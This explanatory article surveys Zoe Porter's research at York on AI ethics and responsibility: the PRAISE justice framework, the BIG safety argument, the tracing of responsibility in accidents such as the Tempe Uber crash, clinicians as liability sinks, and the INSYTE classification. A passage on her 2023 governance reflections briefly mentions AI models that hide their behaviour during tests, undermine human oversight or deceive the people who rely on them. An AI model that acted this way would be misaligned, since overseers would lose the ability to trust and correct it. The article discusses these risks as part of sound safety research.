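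Someone also has to judge whether the case succeeds. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing what position in society they would occupy. Porter and her co-authors doubt that real negotiators could reason this way, so they would hold them to the shared aim of a result that everyone affected could accept. They want the most vulnerable groups to take part, along with an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on that aim. They admit that the most powerful would otherwise get their way. They don't explain who would appoint the ethicist, or what happens if the parties never agree. They also suggest that regulators could use PRAISE to review or audit a system, which looks like the better safeguard, since a regulator may have the power to refuse approval.

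They also don't settle who counts as affected. The list could include those who mine the minerals for the taxi's electronics, the workers who label its training images, and future generations. A shorter list makes the work manageable, but they warn that it can become "wilful myopia".

### PRAISE in York's BIG Argument

York's engineers gave PRAISE its most prominent role in the BIG paper, published in March 2025. BIG, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", is meant to combine the separate arguments about an AI system into one safety case. Porter isn't among the paper's seven authors, but PRAISE provides the basis for the argument at the top. Habli and colleagues reproduce the PRAISE justice diagram and place the engineering arguments underneath, first for the whole system and then for the AI model inside it, which may be single-purpose or general-purpose, such as a large language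 model. A claim that a model is accurate enough therefore has to connect, eventually, to a claim about who bears the remaining risk. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which funds the programme, lists PRAISE first among the three York methods behind BIG in *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

Habli and colleagues adopt PRAISE but don't test it further. They say there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into engineering requirements, and illustrate one with a robot that helps people dress at home. Because the user is partly undressed, the robot also controls the curtains and the heating, and its designers need rules for when privacy or safety should come first. The method for writing those rules is separate from PRAISE but could supply evidence for a PRAISE argument. Habli and colleagues also call for more case studies of real AI systems.

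### Porter on AI governance in 2023

Porter (2023) applied the same concerns to public policy in *Reflections on AI Governance in 2023*, published on 8 November 2023, soon after the British government's AI Safety Summit. Much of the debate that year was about malicious people misusing powerful AI. Porter took that danger seriously, but didn't want it to distract from the technology's inherent limitations, which can cause harm even when people use a system as intended. For example, generative models produce confident-sounding falsehoods, and vision systems can detect objects that aren't there.

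Porter also contrasted losing control of AI in the long term with losing it gradually now. The summit had discussed whether very advanced AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. She called this question speculative, though she thought raising it filled a gap. She also pointed to less dramatic problems that were already urgent. For example, the NHS seemed likely to insist that clinicians have the final say over treatment. That works when the AI is obviously wrong, but in a borderline case a clinician may be legally safer going along with it.

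She also wanted governments to move on from "tolerable risk" to what she called "equitable safety". She accepted that some risk will always remain, and supported international work on how much is acceptable. But a risk can be small enough to tolerate and still fall on people who get nothing in return. So she wanted a compelling reason for deploying a system, a fair distribution of its risks and benefits, and some control for the people it affects, which is essentially PRAISE applied to policy.

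Governments can work on both sides of each contrast, and Porter didn't suggest otherwise. She made her remark about speculation in 2023. By March 2025, Habli and colleagues considered it a concern in any setting if models hide their behaviour during tests or undermine human oversight, and they wanted high confidence that models don't do these things. The two kinds of control are also connected, because people used to accepting a system's advice are less likely to notice when a more capable system deceives them.

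As of January 2026, White Rose Research Online's *Items where authors include "Porter, Zoe"* lists no later article devoted to AI escaping human control. The listed paper closest to advanced AI presents INSYTE, a framework that Porter and 15 co-authors developed for classifying AI systems, from traditional ones to agentic ones, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The paper was then in press at a computing journal.

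## Tracing responsibility for AI, and her posts from 2022 to 2026

PRAISE deals with the decision to use a system. Over the same years, Porter returned to the subject of her thesis, who is responsible when a system does harm. This time she worked with lawyers and engineers who wanted something they could apply to real accidents. Much of this work came out of Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS), a York project led by Ibrahim Habli and funded by the public body UK Research and Innovation.

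According to the University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)*, the main output would be a "responsibility assurance case", whose claim would be that people had adequately and completely traced and allocated responsibility for a system. The university's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* explains that tracing means following an outcome back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users. Allocating means assigning roles and working out in advance who would be legally liable and morally responsible if something went wrong.

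Porter's colleagues on AR-TAS included McDermid, the tort lawyer Phillip Morgan, the political philosopher Annette Zimmermann, and Philippa Ryan, an engineer with more than 20 years' experience of safety-critical software. Paul Noordhof, who had co-supervised Porter's thesis, brought expertise in causation. Partners such as Ufonia, the self-driving company Wayve and Bradford's hospital trust were to help choose and run case studies.

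### Explaining an outcome and answering for it

Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (2022) that people who call for "accountability" may want an explanation, or they may want someone to face consequences such as blame, a fine or an order to pay compensation. The person who has to explain can be different from the one who faces the consequences. After an accident, for example, an employee may have to give evidence in court even though only the employer owed the victim a legal duty.

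Explanations also differ in kind. Suppose an AI system recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. Someone can describe the recommendation, or say that the insulin lowered the patient's glucose, without showing that insulin was the right treatment. Explainability tools help with descriptions and, to some extent, with causes, but people have to provide the justification, as Porter and McDermid had argued in 2021. Porter and colleagues worried that a company could be very open about how its model works without ever answering for the harm it did.

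A good justification doesn't always help in law either. Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay even if it wasn't at fault. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* similarly distinguishes the question of who is to blame for harm from the question of who must pay compensation, and argues that neither answer implies the other.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). McDermid and Porter wrote *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* before the courts had settled whether the car's operator was liable. They wrote that if she turned out to be blameless,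 nobody would be liable for the death, an outcome they found morally "very unsatisfactory".

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the operator, who had been distracted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Ryan, Porter, Habli and McDermid returned to the case that year in a conference paper, which White Rose Research Online lists as *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) cite it, among other sources, to show that Uber's own failings mattered. The company hadn't put enough protection into the car, built a good safety culture or hired engineers with the right safety knowledge.

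### "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O"

*Unravelling responsibility for AI*, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) first posted as a preprint, contains the framework behind much of this work. They think discussions of responsibility for AI go wrong because people use one word for several relations, and they propose putting each claim in the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". Anyone who does this has to specify who is responsible, for what, and in what sense.

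The actor can be an AI system, an individual human or an institution, such as a manufacturer or regulator. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, such as an injury. An asterisk marks the decisions, actions and omissions of machines, to distinguish, for example, a ship's failure to turn (an omission*) from an engineer's failure to test the ship.

The framework has four senses of "responsible", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal, role, legal liability and moral. Porter and her co-authors illustrate them with an invented accident at sea. A remote operator on shore sees that the crewless cargo ship they are controlling is going to hit a crewed vessel. Before the operator can change its course, the connection fails and the ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining hard, and salt has built up on the camera lenses because nobody has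 maintained them properly. The ship's neural network has learned to handle poor images, but not ones this bad, and it doesn't identify the other vessel in time. The other vessel's crew expect the ship to follow the collision regulations. By the time they realise that it won't, they can't get out of the way, and several of them die.

The analysis starts with causes. An actor is causally responsible for an occurrence if it was *a* cause, even a minor one. The test is whether it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The salt was a cause of the collision if the salt, the rain and the lost connection were together enough to produce it, but the rain and the lost connection wouldn't have been enough without the salt. The first diagrams show these links as arrows between actors and occurrences, without ranking them. Causing something is necessary for being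 legally liable or morally responsible for it, but not sufficient. Porter and her co-authors therefore think safety investigators can discuss causes without implying blame, although NHS England advises its investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks and the moral and legal duties that come with an actor's role, though a machine can have only tasks. Porter and colleagues say that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. A role that requires a person to take instant control of a self-driving car is not achievable. In the ship example, they assume that the owner, the manufacturer, the remote operator and the suppliers of the cameras, communications and collision-avoidance software all had legal duties.

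The paper's discussion of legal liability concentrates on common-law systems such as England's. A crime generally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. A claim in negligence requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covered. The families of the dead sailors might find it very hard to trace the software's failure to anyone's carelessness, so they might sue whoever made or maintained the cameras. The diagram has a solid arrow for a successful claim against the ship's manufacturer and dashed arrows for claims that others might face.

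Moral responsibility comes in two forms. A harm is attributable to people if they helped cause it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are also accountable, and so deserve blame, if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally owe one another. The remote operator couldn't send a signal over a dead connection, so the failure to send one isn't attributable to the operator. But perhaps the operator could have warned the other crew, and the diagram includes this possibility. The owner probably could have foreseen that dirty cameras would make a collision more likely.

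The diagrams are mainly useful for making people look beyond whoever was closest to the accident, and for showing where someone's role was vague or impossible. They don't determine how much responsibility each actor bears. They also get crowded quickly, and even this simplified example leaves out the regulators.

### How the framework differs from her thesis

In the framework, a machine can cause harm but can't be legally or morally responsible for it. Porter and her co-authors exclude machines because AI systems "cannot choose not to act as they do", while other philosophers exclude them for lacking consciousness or understanding.

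That leaves less room for change than Porter's thesis, which allowed that a machine could in principle become a moral agent and bear some responsibility. The thesis also relied on Fischer and Ravizza's view that control doesn't require being able to do otherwise. If that view is right, it isn't obvious why a machine couldn't be responsible just because it has no alternative. But the 2025 paper covers this in one sentence, as a working assumption shared by eight authors, so it is weak evidence that Porter had changed her mind.

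Unlike the thesis, which left companies out, the framework treats institutions as moral agents, but only in the weak sense that their agency reduces to that of their members.

The most important difference concerns harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In the thesis, people who delegate a task to a machine must still answer for such harm, but in the framework it isn't attributable to them. Read strictly, the framework reopens the gap that Porter had tried to close, even though the paper says responsibility must trace back to people and institutions so that it doesn't "simply evaporate".

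Much depends on how specific the foresight has to be. The ship's manufacturer probably couldn't have predicted this exact combination of salt, rain and failed connection, but it could have predicted that the software would sometimes miss a vessel. If that is enough, few harms from machine learning are unforeseeable. Porter and her co-authors ask whether the manufacturer should have seen that the problem was serious enough to kill someone, but don't answer. They don't need to in their example, because somebody neglected the cameras. A collision in which everyone had done their job would be a harder test.

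### Responsibility as evidence of safety

*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (2025), a follow-up by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, turns the diagrams into evidence for a safety case. Engineers first draw who is supposed to do what. They then mark ways each task could fail, using words such as "late" or "insufficient", and consider how this affects everyone's responsibilities. The paper treats moral responsibility as having to justify one's conduct, without implying blame, because fear of blame discourages people from reporting safety problems.

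They apply this to Tempe. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost the record of her path each time, so it couldn't predict where she was going and warned the operator late. Uber had also underestimated how inattentive people become when they trust a system, and didn't monitor the operator properly. The diagram shows how failures elsewhere made the operator's job harder, without excusing her. Ryan and colleagues regard Uber's out-of-court settlement with the victim's family as a missed chance for a court to rule on civil liability.

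The method may be more useful before an accident. The other example is a tool under development that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of complications, such as a heart attack, within six months. Its training data contained 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones, and the records of the more deprived patients had more missing values. Clinics had kept the records to look after patients, so nobody had been responsible for making them suitable for training AI. Drawing the model led Porter and her co-authors to give the developer the new task of compensating for the bias.

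This is a concrete result, though an engineer might have reached it by examining the data. It is also more modest than the complete responsibility assurance case that AR-TAS had promised. The authors acknowledge that they still need to try the method on a real safety case.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Clinicians could end up in the same position as the Tempe operator. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and eight co-authors, including Porter, compare clinicians to a heat sink, which draws heat away from a machine. Usually, an AI system recommends a treatment, such as insulin, and a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. Under NHS guidance in England, the clinician makes the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Yet the clinician may not know, for example, that the system is less accurate for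 some ethnic groups.

The law makes the clinician the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer has to prove a defect in software that even experts struggle to interpret. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 may not cover the software if it came without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the employer, which is vicariously liable, can afford to pay. The clinician could ask the developer for a contribution, but the developer may have excluded this by contract.

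The image of the clinician as a sink fits less well when the employer bears the cost, as it often does. Lawton and colleagues reply that the claim still depends on finding the clinician at fault. Clinicians involved in such incidents can also suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and if they can't find out why the AI was wrong, they lose the chance to learn from the mistake.

They suggest reforming product liability and changing what the AI does. It could predict the effects of each treatment and leave the recommendation to the clinician, or talk with the patient and clinician together. The Shared CAIRE project (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) then compared six arrangements, including one with no AI. Clinicians held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section, using software that only looked like a working AI. Other clinicians then read the transcripts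 and judged whether the decisions were acceptable.

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians generally preferred a tool that gave them relevant information, such as the risk of a uterine rupture, without a recommendation. Some thought the recommendations made complicated decisions look simple or ignored what the patient wanted. One found the version that chatted with patients too wordy. Clinicians and patient representatives widely expected the clinician to be liable if something went wrong.

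The white paper's main advice is that AI tools should give clinicians information, and that hospitals shouldn't deploy tools that recommend treatments until the law on product liability has changed. The title refers to the danger that clinicians will simply turn off tools that burden them. It also recommends that:

- companies train clinicians and tell them about a tool's purpose, limits and training data;
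- nobody treat an AI tool as a senior colleague to whom clinicians should defer;
- clinicians use their judgement about whether to tell patients that they used AI;
- developers design tools with the people who will use them, and get the amount of information right.

The preference for information seems sensible, but it may not protect clinicians as much as the authors hope. A "high risk" label can push a clinician towards treatment almost as strongly as a recommendation. The diabetes tool in the paper on evidencing responsibility doesn't recommend treatments, yet Ryan, Porter and colleagues still describe the clinician who uses it as a potential liability sink. One clinician in the Shared CAIRE study wouldn't risk their professional registration on the model's statistics. Changing the law would address the problem more directly.

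The advice on disclosure is also in some tension with PRAISE, which relies on transparency and, where possible, consent. Lawton and colleagues worry that telling patients about a disagreement with the AI could alarm them, though they want patients to have information about their rights.

The MPS Foundation paid for Shared CAIRE, and the repository record for the liability-sinks article lists the Medical Protection Society as a funder. The society protects clinicians professionally, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the legal argument doesn't depend on who paid for it. Medical Protection has also called for law reform and used the term "liability sink", according to Mondaq's *doctors bots and the buck*.

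### Classifying AI systems with INSYTE

To decide who should do what, people also need to know what kind of system they have. Industries usually rank systems on a single scale of autonomy. In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) argue that this puts very different machines on the same level. Carmakers have resorted to labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because it is unclear what counts as Level 3.

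INSYTE scores a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight characteristics:

- how little of its behaviour people have specified, and how well it adapts;
- the breadth and depth of what it can do;
- how varied its surroundings are, and how much they change;
- how far it operates without human intervention, and without human oversight.

The scores are plotted on a chart with eight axes, which allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible patterns. A chatbot that does many things under close supervision looks different on the chart from a robot that does one thing without supervision. According to the University of York's *INSYTE*, the team drew on 25 earlier projects, had outside evaluators test the framework in two rounds, and provides a free online tool for making the charts. INSYTE describes a system more precisely than a single level does, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. The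 paper also takes no position on whether machines could ever have moral autonomy.

### Her posts at York

The University of York's AR-TAS team page describes Porter as a Research Associate with the AAIP in the Department of Computer Science. By November 2023, when she published her reflections on AI governance, she was a Research Fellow. In 2024 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), another partnership between York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, succeeded the AAIP. The 2025 paper on evidencing responsibility gives the CfAA as her affiliation. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* lists her as a principal investigator and the ethics lead of Shared CAIRE.

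Her latest documented affiliation is York's Department of Computer Science, listed in the INSYTE paper of August 2025. The CfAA's team page didn't include her in August 2026. That doesn't show she had left the university, since the INSYTE paper had already listed her under the department alone, while listing many of her York co-authors under the CfAA.
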